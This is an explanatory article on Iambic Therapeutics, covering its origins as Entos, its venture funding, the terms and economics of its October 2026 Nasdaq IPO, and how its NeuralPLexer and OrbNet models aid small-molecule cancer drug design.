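# Iambic Therapeutics and its October 2026 initial public offering

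## What is Iambic Therapeutics, and what must a reader know about drug development?

Iambic Therapeutics is a company in San Diego, California, that uses machine learning and automated laboratories to design drugs, mainly for cancer. On 14 October 2026 it held its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the public. It sold 9.375 million shares at $16 each and raised $150 million, as Wu reported in *Iambic, an AI drug discovery specialist, banks $150M in an IPO* (2026). The shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange the next day under the symbol IAM.

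Iambic's drugs are small molecules, which are chemically made compounds. Unlike antibodies and other large biological drugs, they are usually small enough for patients to take as a pill. None has reached the market, and the most advanced, IAM1363, is still in the first stage of human testing.

### From Entos to Iambic

Tom Miller of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and Fred Manby of the University of Bristol in England started the company under the name Entos. Both worked in computational chemistry, the use of computers to calculate how molecules behave. Entos licensed intellectual property from both universities.

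Iambic has given two founding years. In a July 2021 release, Iambic (2021), then called Entos, gave the year as 2019, and it repeated that year in June 2024. Iambic (2025) gave 2020 instead, as does BIO's *Iambic* (2026), a profile for the annual convention of the biotechnology industry's trade body. University of Bristol's *Entos, Inc. announces a $53m funding raise to develop its AI-driven platform* (2021) probably explains the difference, since it reports that Miller and Manby founded the company in 2019 but that operations only began in earnest in spring 2020, when the first outside money came in.

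Entos began as a software business. Whether a molecule sticks to a protein depends on how electrons are arranged around its atoms. Chemists can calculate that arrangement using quantum mechanics, but an accurate calculation for one drug-sized molecule can take hours, and a chemist may want answers for thousands of molecules. The company's first product, OrbNet, used a neural network to predict the result of a slow, accurate quantum calculation from a quick, rough one. The aim, according to Fierce Biotech's *Entos collects $53M to bring quantum tech to AI drug design*, was to match the accuracy of certain quantum methods with a hundredth to a thousandth of the computation, or less. Such software is also useful outside medicine. In March 2021 Entos signed a three-year deal with the chemicals company Dow to help develop catalysts for polyolefins, a family of polymers common in plastics.

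That summer, after a year of building software with about 25 scientists and engineers, Entos concluded that its tools would be worth most if it used them to make its own drugs. It appointed Tim Cernak as chief scientific officer and Sarah Trice as chief operating officer, both after long careers at the drug company Merck. It also opened laboratories in San Diego and set out to hire medicinal chemists, biologists and pharmacologists. As a drug owner, Entos would keep the revenue from drugs that worked and pay for those that failed, whereas a software supplier collects its fee in either case.

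By October 2023 Entos had become Iambic Therapeutics and was preparing two cancer drugs for human testing. IAM1363 was in a phase 1 trial by June 2024.

### Who paid for it

Start-ups of this kind raise money in rounds, each time selling investors a new series of preferred shares (Series A, Series B and so on) at a negotiated price. If the company is sold or closes, holders of preferred shares get their money back before ordinary shareholders do. At an IPO, preferred shares normally convert into ordinary ones.

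Forge's *Iambic Therapeutics IPO* lists the company's funding rounds. Forge runs a marketplace for shares in private companies and estimates valuations from the certificates of incorporation that companies file. The table shows Forge's figures beside those that Iambic announced.

| Date | Round | Iambic's figure | Forge's figure | Forge's valuation after the round | Main investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
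| April 2020 | Seed | – | $2.5M | $8.4M | Nexus, Freeflow |
| July 2021 | Series A | $53M | $69.2M | $173.6M | Coatue and Catalio (leads), OrbiMed, Sequoia |
| October 2023 | Series B | $100M | $106.2M | $275.6M | Ascenta and Abingworth (leads), NVIDIA, Illumina Ventures |
| June 2024 | Series B extension | $50M | $65.4M | $382.7M | Mubadala Capital and Exor Ventures (leads), Qatar Investment Authority |
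| November 2025 | Series B-3 | over $100M | $119.3M | $557.2M | ARK, Regeneron Ventures, Mubadala, Sequoia, others |
| April 2026 | Series B-4 | – | $32.8M | $671.1M | undisclosed |

Technology and life-science venture funds provided the early money, and the sovereign wealth funds of Abu Dhabi and Qatar invested later. The Series A paid for the laboratories. The Series B was to pay for the first clinical trial, and the company had sought only $80 million, Miller told Endpoints News for *AI-driven biotech Iambic snags $100M to enter the clinic next year*. The November 2025 round closed shortly after Iambic presented patient data for IAM1363 at a European cancer congress. Its investors included Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati, the law firm that had advised Iambic on the Series B.

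*Iambic Therapeutics, Inc* also covers the company's last private sale of shares. It is an online summary of a form that Iambic filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 8 April 2026. Iambic was offering up to $50 million of shares and had by then sold $27.8 million to seven investors.

These numbers add up to less than the total usually reported. Wu put Iambic's private funding at $462 million, and Bell (2026), in *Iambic CEO on taking an AI drug company public*, put it at close to half a billion dollars. Iambic's own announcements add up to a little over $300 million, and Forge's list adds up to $395 million. Forge's and Iambic's figures probably differ partly because they were calculated differently. Forge's amounts match the number of shares in each series multiplied by the price, so they may include shares that Iambic issued after it announced a round, or gave to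 lenders in exchange for earlier loans. Forge's total is still about $67 million less than Wu's. If Iambic eventually sold all of the $50 million on offer in April, that would account for about $17 million of the gap. It is unclear where the rest came from.

Iambic's reputation as an "NVIDIA-backed" company dates from its Series B, when NVIDIA, which makes the chips that most AI models run on, was one of a dozen investors Iambic (2023) named. Two other investors led the round. Iambic did not list NVIDIA among the investors in 2024 or 2025, though the 2025 list ends with "and others". None of the nine directors on the April 2026 form comes from NVIDIA.

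The two companies also do business with each other. Iambic trains and runs its models on NVIDIA processors and uses BioNeMo, NVIDIA's cloud service for drug discovery. It also planned to offer one of its own models to other BioNeMo users. Fierce Biotech's *Iambic ups rhythm in AI-enabled race to clinic* noted that NVIDIA was then investing in several biotechnology companies that use its products. One of them, Evozyne, had announced an $81 million round a week before Iambic's. NVIDIA's minority investment in Iambic, whose size is unknown, is weak evidence about the drugs because NVIDIA has an interest in seeing more drug companies buy computing. The specialist life-science funds that led the Series B had more reason to examine the drugs.

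### From a protein to an approved drug

A drug project usually starts with a target, most often a protein whose activity drives a disease. IAM1363 targets HER2, a growth-signalling protein on the cell surface that drives some breast, lung and other cancers when cells make too much of it or carry a mutated form. Several approved drugs already treat cancer by attacking HER2, so researchers know the approach can work. With a new target, they may learn only years later, in patients, that blocking the protein does little good.

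Chemists then search for a molecule that binds to the target. The first ones they find are rarely usable. They may bind too weakly, block related proteins that healthy tissue needs, or break down in the liver before reaching a tumour. The chemists make and test variants, often many hundreds, and a change that fixes one fault can easily bring back another. Iambic's models are meant to shorten this stage. At the end of it, the company chooses one molecule, called the candidate, to test in people.

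Before that testing can start, the company gives the candidate to animals, usually of two species, to find out which organs it harms and at what dose. It sends the results to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in an investigational new drug application (IND), a request for permission to begin human trials. If the FDA does not object within 30 days, the trial may go ahead.

Using the records of large drug companies, Paul, Mytelka and colleagues estimated in *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010) that it takes about five and a half years to get from choosing a target to the first human trial, and that roughly one project in three gets that far. Miller told Endpoints News in 2023 that Iambic could go from launching a programme to an IND in about 24 months.

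Human testing has three phases. In phase 1, doctors give the drug to a few dozen people, gradually raising the dose, to learn what is safe and how the body handles the drug. Most phase 1 trials enrol healthy volunteers, but cancer drugs are often too toxic for that, so they are tested in patients, usually those whose earlier treatments have stopped working. A phase 1 cancer trial can therefore give an early hint of benefit through the objective response rate, which is the share of patients whose tumours shrink by at least a set amount. Phase 2 is the first main test of whether the drug helps, in perhaps a hundred or a few hundred patients with the same disease. Phase 3 compares the drug with the existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, and the company then applies for approval.

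The FDA sometimes approves cancer drugs early based on tumour shrinkage in a fairly small trial, on condition that the company confirms the benefit afterwards. Companies therefore use the term "registrational trial" for any trial designed to support an application for approval, whatever its phase.

Most drug candidates fail. In *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), BIO and the data firms Informa Pharma Intelligence and QLS Advisors calculated how many of 9,704 drug programmes moved on from each stage.

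| Stage | Average length | Share moving on, all diseases | Share moving on, cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52.0% | 48.8% |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 28.9% | 24.6% |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 57.8% | 47.7% |
| FDA review | 1.3 years | 90.6% | 92.0% |
| Phase 1 to approval | 10.5 years | 7.9% | 5.3% |

Each success rate in the bottom row is the product of the rates above it. For cancer, 0.488 × 0.246 × 0.477 × 0.920 is about 0.053, or roughly one approval for every nineteen programmes that enter phase 1. A programme here means one drug in one disease, so a drug that fails in lung cancer and succeeds in breast cancer counts as one failure and one success. The lengths are averages over all diseases.

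Most failures happen in Phase 2. A drug can reach that phase if people tolerate it and the body absorbs and clears it acceptably. To get past it, the drug has to act on a protein that matters to the disease, and strongly enough for patients to benefit. Good chemistry can strengthen the drug's action, but that won't help if the protein is the wrong one. A company that works on a proven target such as HER2 avoids much of that risk but faces more competition, because its drug has to improve on the ones doctors already prescribe.

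### Why a company with nothing to sell sells shares

A drug earns nothing from patients until a regulator approves it, and its trials cost more as it advances because each phase generally needs more patients and hospitals than the one before. Banks lend little against a molecule with a one-in-nineteen chance of approval. Larger drug companies may pay for access to a smaller company's technology or for rights to its drugs, and Iambic has several such partners, but the smaller company then gives up part of what the drugs might earn. The remaining option is to sell shares in the company. Iambic had sold shares privately for six years, and the result was one drug in early trials and others close behind. Later trials cost more, and venture funds, which have to return money to their own investors after a set number of years, also want a way to sell their shares.

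An IPO meets both needs. The company sells new shares and keeps the proceeds, less the banks' fees. Earlier investors can sell their shares on the public market, usually after waiting about six months. In exchange, the company has to publish its accounts every quarter, and its share price shows each day how investors value it. The offering price valued Iambic at about $758 million, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Iambic's $150M IPO Tests the Promise of AI-Designed Cancer Drugs* (2026).

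US law requires a company to file a prospectus with the SEC before it sells shares to the public. The prospectus, part of a filing called Form S-1, describes the company's business, finances and risks. Investors can sue the company, its directors and the banks over false or misleading statements in the filing, so companies write it more carefully than a press release. The prospectus is also meant to persuade investors to buy the shares. Wu highlighted the claim in Iambic's filings that its approach could "disrupt legacy drug discovery paradigms".

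Iambic filed the first public version of its registration statement (Form S-1) on 21 September 2026, with no price or number of shares, as 24/7 Wall St. noted in *Iambic Therapeutics (IAM) files S-1 to bring AI drug discovery public* (2026). Four banks led the offering: J.P. Morgan, Jefferies, BofA Securities and Citigroup. On 8 October the company filed an amended version with a range of $15 to $17 a share. This allowed the roadshow to begin, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Iambic Therapeutics sets $15 to $17 range* (2026). In a roadshow, executives present the company to large investors, and the banks record how many shares each fund would take and at what price. The company and the banks use these orders to set the final price. Iambic's roadshow lasted less than a week.

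## What were the terms of the share offering?

Iambic and its banks set the price at $16 a share on Wednesday 14 October, when the roadshow ended. Trading opened the next day on the Nasdaq Global Select Market, the exchange's tier with the strictest entry requirements. Buyers were due to pay for and receive their shares on Friday 16 October, according to *英伟达支持的AI制药公司Iambic IPO定价16美元 预计募资1.5亿美元* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

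The public process took 23 days. According to pharmaphorum's *Iambic files IPO after signing up AbbVie as new partner* (2026), Iambic filed for the IPO, released a new version of its AI platform and signed a multi-year alliance with the large US drug company AbbVie, all within one day in September. The alliance was therefore fresh news for investors reading the prospectus that week. Most companies send the SEC confidential drafts first, and US law then requires them to publish the filing at least 15 days before the roadshow. Iambic announced its price range 17 days after the public filing, so if it took this route, it moved about as fast as the law allows.

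### What the price says about demand

A price range is provisional. If orders are strong during the roadshow, the company can raise the range, sell more shares or price above the top. If orders are weak, it can cut the price or the number of shares, or postpone the offering. Iambic did none of these. It offered 9,375,000 shares at launch, according to *Iambic Therapeutics Announces IPO* (2026), a report by the news agency dpa-AFX, and sold exactly that number at the midpoint of the range.

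The four lead banks also decided how many shares each investor got. They had agreed to lead the offering before they collected any orders, so their involvement is weaker evidence of demand than the price, although 24/7 Wall St.'s *Iambic Therapeutics (IAM) prices IPO at $16, raising $150 million on Nasdaq* (2026) took it as a sign of strong demand from large investors. The midpoint price suggests that orders came in about as the banks expected, but the shares then rose by more than half in two days, so the banks may have underestimated demand.

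Bell described the sum as well below what many other biotechnology companies had raised in their 2026 IPOs. More than 20 had listed by early October, according to pharmaphorum's *Iambic prices its IPO, seeking to raise up to $160m* (2026), though the pace had slowed over the previous couple of months.

### How much of the company the new investors bought

At $16 a share, the reported market value of $758 million corresponds to about 47.4 million shares outstanding. Buyers in the IPO got 9.375 million new shares, or 19.8% of Iambic.

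The same share count explains the higher valuation reported in the week before the pricing. On 9 October pharmaphorum gave a figure of "more than $800 million", which is what 47.4 million shares would be worth at the top of the price range.

| Price per share | Money raised | Market value after the offering |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | $140.6M | $711M |
| $16 | $150.0M | $758M |
| $17 | $159.4M | $805M |

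pharmaphorum put the lowest possible proceeds at $135 million, which must be a slip, since 9.375 million shares at $15 come to $140.6 million.

The count of 47.4 million shares probably excludes stock options, as valuations in news reports usually do. Stock options give employees the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. When employees exercise them, the company issues new shares and everyone else's percentage falls a little, so the new investors' stake, counting options, is probably somewhat below a fifth.

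The $758 million valuation includes the $150 million that investors had just paid in. Without that money, they valued Iambic at about $608 million, or $16 for each of the 38 million older shares. This pre-money valuation covers the drugs, the AI platform, the partnerships and whatever cash was already in the bank. The IPO did not in itself reduce the value of the earlier owners' stakes. Someone who owned 10% of Iambic before the IPO had a stake worth $60.8 million, and afterwards owned about 8% of a company worth $758 million, which is the same amount.

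The new investors paid more per share, on average, than earlier ones had. If private investors put in $462 million, as Wu reported, they and the company's founders and staff together paid about $12 for each of the 38 million older shares. IPO buyers supplied about a quarter of all the money shareholders had put into Iambic and received a fifth of the company. Early investors had taken a larger risk, because Iambic had no drug in human trials when they invested.

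### Was $16 more or less than investors paid in April?

Forge estimated that Iambic was worth $671 million after its private sale of shares in April 2026. The IPO's pre-money valuation is comparable to that estimate because both exclude the money raised in the IPO. Taken at face value, the two figures show that Iambic's valuation fell 9% in six months. Venture investors call a share sale at a lower valuation a down round, and it usually means that the company has disappointed.

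The comparison is too weak to support that conclusion, because the two valuations are based on different share counts. Forge gives the April price as $3.26 a share, which implies about 206 million shares at a $671 million valuation. Iambic had only about 38 million just before the IPO. A reverse split, in which a company combines several old shares into one new share, probably explains the difference. Companies often do this before an IPO to bring the share price into the range fund managers are used to, and it doesn't change the company's value.

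Comparing the IPO price with the April price requires knowing how many old shares went into each new one. If all of the 206 million shares Forge counted had been issued, the ratio was about 5.4 to 1, the April price was equivalent to $17.66, and IPO investors paid 9% less. But Forge's figures come from certificates of incorporation, which list the shares a company may issue, so the count may include employee options and preferred shares that Iambic never sold. If such shares made up about a tenth of the total, the ratio falls to about 4.9 to 1 and the April price becomes $16, the same as the IPO price. If they made up more than that, the IPO price was higher than the April price. Start-ups commonly set aside between a tenth and a fifth of their shares for staff, so the IPO price was probably close to the April price, but it could have been above or below it.

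### ARK and Duquesne

Two existing shareholders, ARK Investment Management and Duquesne Family Office, indicated before the pricing that they might buy up to a combined $60 million of shares in the offering. ARK runs funds focused on new technology and had taken part in Iambic's private round of November 2025. Duquesne manages the fortune of the American investor Stanley Druckenmiller. At $16 a share, $60 million would buy 3.75 million shares, or 40% of the offering and about 8% of the company, on top of what the two already held.

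Lawyers call such a statement an indication of interest, and it is not binding. US law does not allow a company to sell shares, or accept money for them, until the SEC has declared the registration statement effective, which normally happens within hours of the pricing. Until then, an investor can only say what it would like to buy. ARK and Duquesne were free to buy fewer shares or none, and the banks could give them less than they wanted. The same is true of every order banks collect on a roadshow. A company names investors in its prospectus when their purchases would be large enough to matter to other buyers.

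If the two bought the full amount, Iambic and its banks had to find outside buyers for only $90 million of stock, or 5.6 million shares. That affects how to interpret the price, because selling $90 million to outsiders is much easier than selling them $150 million. Existing shareholders are also poor judges of a fair price in one respect, since a failed IPO would have cut the value of the shares they already owned. On the other hand, they had followed the company from the inside and were willing to invest more at the same price as new investors, and ARK had last invested less than a year before.

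Earlier shareholders normally have to wait 180 days before they can sell, which for Iambic would be until about 12 April 2027. If ARK and Duquesne keep the shares they bought, only about 5.6 million shares, or 12% of the company, will be available to trade until then, so a fairly small number of buyers or sellers can move the price a lot. After that, up to 38 million more shares can come onto the market.

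Both firms must report their US shareholdings to the SEC after each quarter. The reports for the end of December, due in mid-February 2027, should show roughly how much they bought.

### What the banks took, and their option on more shares

The $150 million is the gross amount, which is what the buyers paid. Iambic received less. In a typical US offering, the banks buy the shares from the company at a discount, resell them at the offering price, and keep the difference as their fee. For example, when Immuneering, another company developing cancer drugs, went public in 2021 at $15 a share, the banks kept $1.05, or 7%, and the company got $13.95, according to its prospectus.

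Banks customarily charge 7 per cent on US offerings of this size. At that rate, Iambic's banks would have kept $1.12 a share, or $10.5 million in all, and passed $139.5 million to the company. Lawyers, accountants and listing fees usually cost a few million dollars more, so Iambic's net proceeds were probably around $136 million.

The banks also had the right to buy up to 1,406,250 more shares from Iambic within 30 days, 金融界 reported. This is 15% of the offering, the most that US rules allow, and nearly every IPO has a similar option. At $16 each, the extra shares would bring in another $22.5 million before fees.

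The option is meant to help the banks steady the share price in the first weeks. They usually begin by selling 15% more shares than the company has issued to them, so they owe their customers shares they don't yet have. If the price falls below $16, they buy the missing shares on the stock exchange for less than they sold them for. Their buying helps hold the price up, and the company issues no further shares and receives no further money. If the price rises, buying on the exchange would lose them money, so they use the option to buy the missing shares from the company at the offering price less their fee.

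Iambic's shares stood at about $24.50 on 16 October, according to Bell. Banks normally sell extra shares in an offering, and if these banks did so, buying those shares on the exchange at that price would have cost them about $12 million more than they had sold them for. They would therefore have had strong reason to use their option to buy the shares from Iambic instead, unless the price fell back below $16. It is unconfirmed whether they used the option before it ran out in mid-November. If they did, Iambic would have raised $172.5 million in all, or about $160 million after the banks' fee, and the new investors would own 22% of the company.

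### What Iambic plans to spend the money on

Before the pricing, Iambic listed four uses for the money, which together come to $125 million. pharmaphorum reported the amounts.

| Use | Amount | Share of the $125M |
|---|---|---|
| Midstage trials of IAM1363, the HER2 drug | $75M | 60% |
| Phase 1/2 trials of IAM217, for breast and ovarian cancer | $15M | 12% |
| Phase 1/2 trials of IAM-C1, mainly for breast cancer | $15M | 12% |
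| Development of the AI platform | $20M | 16% |

A phase 1/2 trial combines the search for a safe dose with an early test of whether the drug works, so doctors don't have to set up a new trial between the two. The difference between the $125 million and the estimated net proceeds is a little over $10 million. Companies normally keep such a remainder for salaries, rent and other general costs.

Iambic is known for its AI, but five sixths of the listed spending goes to clinical trials. This is usual for a drug company at this stage, since hospitals, doctors and scans cost far more than computing. The success of the offering therefore depends mostly on the trials, where Iambic's models are of little further use because chemists fixed the structure of IAM1363 long before any patient took it.

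In their 2010 study of large drug companies, Paul and colleagues assumed that putting one drug through trials cost about $15 million for phase 1, $40 million for phase 2 and $150 million for phase 3. Trials have become more expensive since. Even at the 2010 prices, the money for IAM217 and IAM-C1 would cover little more than finding a dose. The $75 million for IAM1363 would cover phase 2 in one type of cancer, perhaps two, but only half of a phase 3 trial. Iambic could need less at first if IAM1363 won early approval, but it would still have to pay for the confirmatory trial.

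The list shows how Iambic intends to spend the money. Companies reserve the right to change such plans, and a bad trial result for one drug would be a good reason to do so. Nexithon Technologies called Iambic's breakdown unusually specific, which will make any change easier to notice. SEC rules also require a newly listed company to report in its later accounts how it has spent the proceeds.

### How long the money will last

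That depends on how much Iambic loses each year and how much cash it had before the IPO. Reports on the offering focused on its size and planned uses, but earlier funding rounds allow a rough estimate of annual spending. Iambic announced $150 million of new money in its October 2023 Series B and the June 2024 extension, and announced its next round 25 months after the Series B. If it spent about $150 million in those 25 months, it spent about $72 million a year, or $82 million using Forge's larger figures for the same rounds.

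Iambic raised between $128 million and $152 million from November 2025 to April 2026, depending on whose figures one uses. At the earlier rate of spending, it would have had between $50 million and $90 million of that left in October. The $136 million from the IPO would bring the total to roughly $190 million to $220 million, enough for a little over two years at the higher rate of spending and about three at the lower.

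The estimate could be off in either direction. Iambic may hold more than this, because it also earns money from partners and probably had some cash left from each round when it raised the next. But its spending will almost certainly rise, because it is about to run larger trials than before, with three drugs instead of one. The balance sheet for the end of December 2026 will show how much it actually has. It will be the first to include the IPO money, because the offering closed two weeks after the end of the third quarter.

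The average phase 2 programme takes 3.6 years, according to industry figures for 2011 to 2020. Unless IAM1363 moves much faster or a partner takes over part of the cost, Iambic will have to sell more shares before the trials funded by this offering are complete. The lower the share price is then, the more of the company it will give up. Raising another $150 million would take 9.4 million new shares at $16, or 6.1 million at $24.50, the price on the second day of trading.

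## How does Iambic get from a disease protein to a candidate molecule?

Iambic finds its candidates by repeating a cycle of design, synthesis and testing. Models help propose molecules and predict how each would bind to the target protein. Automated equipment makes and tests the most promising ones, and the results go back into the models before the next round. Iambic says a cycle takes one week, but doesn't say how many compounds that includes. The number matters as much as the pace, because testing more molecules in a week yields more information.

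### One turn of the cycle

Suppose the chemists have a molecule that binds weakly to the target, and its core has four positions where they can attach a chemical group. With 50 groups to try at each position, there are 50⁴, or 6.25 million, variants. No laboratory can make them all, so the models have to narrow the choice to a manageable batch.

NeuralPLexer, Iambic's structure model, predicts the three-dimensional arrangement of the protein with a variant bound to it. A separate model, Enchant, predicts properties such as how fast the liver breaks the molecule down. The ranking has to combine these predictions, because the strongest binder is often a poor drug. IAM1363, for example, had to block HER2 without blocking EGFR, a closely related protein whose inhibition causes rash and diarrhoea. Design teams often add a few molecules whose predictions are uncertain, because testing those improves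 the models most.

The laboratory then makes the batch. Machines can measure ingredients, run reactions and purify the products, but they do best with reactions that work reliably on many starting materials, such as joining an acid to an amine. A molecule that takes ten reactions in a row is unlikely to be ready within a week, so the weekly figure probably applies to routine variants of a known core. Changing the core itself may take longer.

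The last step is testing, which starts by measuring how strongly each molecule blocks the target and its close relatives. Other tests measure whether it stops cancer cells growing, dissolves in water and resists breakdown by liver enzymes. The measurements become training data for the next round, an arrangement pharmaphorum describes as a closed loop. Failures are especially useful because chemists mostly publish molecules that worked, and a model trained only on those has trouble recognising a bad design.

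A weekly cycle allows about 50 rounds a year. Chemists who make each batch by hand, or order it from a contractor, usually need several weeks per round. The faster cycle doesn't shorten animal studies or clinical trials, so it may not get drugs to patients sooner.

### How NeuralPLexer turns noise into a structure

Qiao, Nie and colleagues introduced NeuralPLexer in *State-specific protein-ligand complex structure prediction with a multi-scale deep generative model* (2022). Iambic, Caltech and NVIDIA collaborated on the work, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in February 2024.

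The model needs the protein's sequence, which is the order of the amino acids in its chain, and the drug molecule's graph, which lists the molecule's atoms and bonds but not the atoms' positions. From these, it predicts a position in space for every atom in the protein and the molecule, except the hydrogens. Researchers call this co-folding because the model works out the protein's shape and the molecule's placement together.

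NeuralPLexer is a diffusion model, the same kind of model that many image generators use. Its training examples come from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures measured by experiment. During training, the software shifts the atoms of a known structure by random amounts until the structure is unrecognisable, and a neural network learns to recover the original from the scrambled versions. To predict a new structure, the software starts with atoms in random positions and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little of the randomness each time.

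The original NeuralPLexer first generated a contact map, a table of which parts of the protein touch which parts of the molecule, and then placed the individual atoms to fit. Different random starts can lead to different results, so a chemist can ask for several possible poses (positions and orientations of the molecule in the protein).

The second version was trained on 134,000 structures, nearly twice as many as the first, and covered almost every type of structure in the archive, according to Iambic's *Transforming Computational Drug Discovery with NeuralPLexer2* (2024). Iambic wrote that it was using the model to predict the bound structure of every compound in a drug programme. Measuring those structures by experiment would take months, and some proteins never form the crystals that the usual method needs.

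### Why the protein's shape matters

Chemists used docking programs for this task long before co-folding. These programs try to fit the molecule into a measured protein structure, which they usually hold rigid. Docking works well if someone has already measured the protein with a similar molecule bound, but it often fails if the only available structure is of the empty protein, because many proteins change shape when a drug binds.

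Researchers long considered KRAS, a protein that drives many lung and bowel cancers, impossible to drug because its surface seemed to offer nowhere for a small molecule to bind. In 2013 chemists found a pocket that opens only when a molecule is in it, and the first approved KRAS drug followed in 2021. Docking software given the closed shape would have had no pocket to dock into. Qiao, Nie and colleagues tested NeuralPLexer on the mutant form of KRAS that this drug targets, among other proteins, and the model's predicted changes of shape agreed with the experimental structures.

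More recent data show how large the effect can be. OpenBind, a British project that measures drug–protein structures in bulk, chose an enzyme from enterovirus A71 for its first release. Rosetta Commons' *OpenBind releases initial structure and affinity dataset for structure-based machine learning* (2026) reports 925 measured binding events from 699 compounds, none of them in public training sets. A loop beside the enzyme's binding site moves by about 3.9 ångströms when a molecule binds. (An ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre, and two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 Å apart.) Genesis Molecular AI's *Zero-shot Pearl System Surpasses All Cofolding Models on OpenBind* (2026) reports that docking into the empty enzyme succeeded less than 5% of the time. With the measured bound shape, the docking program GNINA succeeded 85% of the time, so most of the difficulty on this enzyme was in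 predicting how the protein moves.

The same issue arises with HER2. It is a kinase, an enzyme that switches other proteins on by attaching phosphate to them. Kinases also switch between active and inactive shapes. Some drugs fit only one shape, so a chemist who targets the wrong one can waste many rounds of design.

### What NeuralPLexer3 changed

Qiao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *NeuralPLexer3*, replaced diffusion with a related method, flow matching. Let x₀ be a random starting arrangement of the atoms and x₁ the true structure. In the simplest version of the method, the atoms travel from one to the other in straight lines, so that at time t, between 0 and 1, they are at

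xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁

and their velocity is x₁ − x₀. During training, the network sees many of these in-between arrangements, and the software penalises the squared difference between the velocity it predicts and the correct one. To generate a structure, the software picks a new x₀ and follows the predicted velocities. Straighter paths need fewer steps, and NeuralPLexer3 takes 40.

The new model also starts from a better arrangement of atoms. The software pulls connected atoms close together, so that each chain begins as a loose ball, instead of scattering the atoms independently. The network then doesn't have to learn that neighbouring atoms in a chain stay near each other.

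These changes were partly a response to AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs had released earlier in 2024. AlphaFold 3 sometimes produced impossible structures, such as molecules with the wrong handedness. Many drug molecules exist in two mirror-image forms, and the wrong form is a different compound that may not bind. NeuralPLexer3 got the handedness and related features right in 98.8% of its predictions. It also ranks predicted structures lower if they have the wrong handedness or overlapping atoms.

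Qiao and colleagues compared the two models on PoseBusters, a benchmark of 308 measured complexes from researchers at the University of Oxford. A prediction must first place the molecule within 2 Å of its measured position. This distance is a root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), the square root of the average squared error across the molecule's atoms. The predicted structure must also be physically plausible, with sensible bond lengths and no overlapping atoms.

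| | NeuralPLexer3 | AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Within 2 Å | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| Within 2 Å and physically plausible | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Time per prediction | about 30 seconds | about 6 minutes |

The two models placed molecules equally well, and NeuralPLexer3's lead comes entirely from producing fewer impossible structures. The lead amounts to about 15 complexes out of 308. The 95% confidence interval for NeuralPLexer3 runs from 72.3% to 81.4%, which includes AlphaFold 3's score, so the lead could be partly luck. (The text of the paper gives 78.4% where its table has 77.9%.)

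The difference in speed is larger, especially since NeuralPLexer3 ran on a cheaper chip. Iambic promoted the model as a way to screen millions of compounds on demand. At 30 seconds per prediction, 100 chips would take about three and a half days to make a million predictions, compared with about six weeks at six minutes per prediction.

Qiao and colleagues also tested whether NeuralPLexer3 can predict how a protein's shape changes when a molecule binds to it. They used proteins that scientists had measured both with and without a bound molecule, and checked which of the two shapes each prediction was closer to. The prediction was closer to the correct shape in 69.9% of bound cases and 67.4% of unbound ones. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model has learned something about how proteins move, but its predictions are still closer to the wrong shape almost a third of the time.

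### What an error of 2 ångströms does to a chemist's decision

Drug molecules often bind to a protein through hydrogen bonds, in which, for example, a nitrogen atom in the drug sits about 3 Å from an oxygen atom in the protein. If the model places the molecule 2 Å too far from that oxygen, the gap appears to be 5 Å, which is too wide for a hydrogen bond. A chemist who trusts the predicted structure may conclude that the nitrogen doesn't contribute to binding and replace it with carbon to help the drug cross cell membranes. The new molecule would then bind far more weakly because it has lost the hydrogen bond.

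Averaging can also hide a serious error. Take a molecule of 30 atoms, not counting hydrogens, that ends in a six-membered ring with a chlorine atom on one side. The model gets everything right except that it turns the ring over. The chlorine is then 5.4 Å from its true position, four ring carbons are off by 2.4 Å each, and the other 25 atoms are exactly right:

RMSD = √((5.4² + 4 × 2.4²) / 30) ≈ 1.3 Å

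This counts as a success in the benchmark. But in the predicted pose, the chlorine points into the surrounding water, and the other side of the ring faces an empty pocket. The chemist adds a group there to fill the pocket. In reality, the chlorine already fills it, and the new group sticks out into the water, where it adds weight but doesn't help the molecule bind. With a weekly cycle, the mistake wastes about a week if someone doubts the pose after seeing the test results.

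Such errors are common. *Pearl* (2025), which introduced a co-folding model from Genesis Molecular AI, examined individual predictions and found that many poses within 2 Å missed critical contacts with the protein. Genesis now argues that chemists often need accuracy better than 1 Å, a threshold at which the models' success rates fall sharply.

### OrbNet and the energy of a pose

A pose can look right but be unlikely because the molecule has to bend into a high-energy shape to adopt it. Chemists call this extra energy strain. At body temperature, every 1.4 kilocalories per mole of strain weakens binding about tenfold, so energy calculations must be accurate to be useful.

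Entos built OrbNet for problems of this kind. The quick quantum calculation that OrbNet starts from uses simplified formulas for the hardest parts and finishes in seconds, but its errors can easily exceed 1.4 kilocalories. The neural network predicts how far off the result is:

accurate energy ≈ quick energy + predicted correction

The network's input is the rough arrangement of electrons from the quick calculation. Because that calculation already accounts for much of the physics, the network has to learn only the correction, which takes fewer examples than learning the whole energy from a list of atoms.

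Iambic still says that building physics into its models reduces the amount of data they need. But when it announced its November 2025 funding round, it highlighted Enchant and NeuralPLexer, and it is unclear how much its chemists use OrbNet today.

### Do the models predict, or remember?

The Protein Data Bank contains many near-duplicate structures. Scientists have measured the structures of some popular kinases hundreds of times, often with similar molecules bound. A model can therefore do well on a "new" kinase complex by reproducing an old one. Critics argue that much of co-folding's success comes from this kind of memorization, which would help little with a protein nobody has studied.

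One way to check for memorization is to sort test cases by how closely they resemble the models' training examples. The benchmark Runs N' Poses, which has 2,600 complexes, includes this information for each protein and each molecule, according to *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026). *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) reports results for 90 molecules in the group least similar to the training examples. AlphaFold 3 got 29% of them right, ESMFold2 28%, Protenix 21% and OpenDDE 16%. AlphaFold 3 scored 80% on PoseBusters. The two tests differ in other ways, but a gap that large is hard to explain without some memorization.

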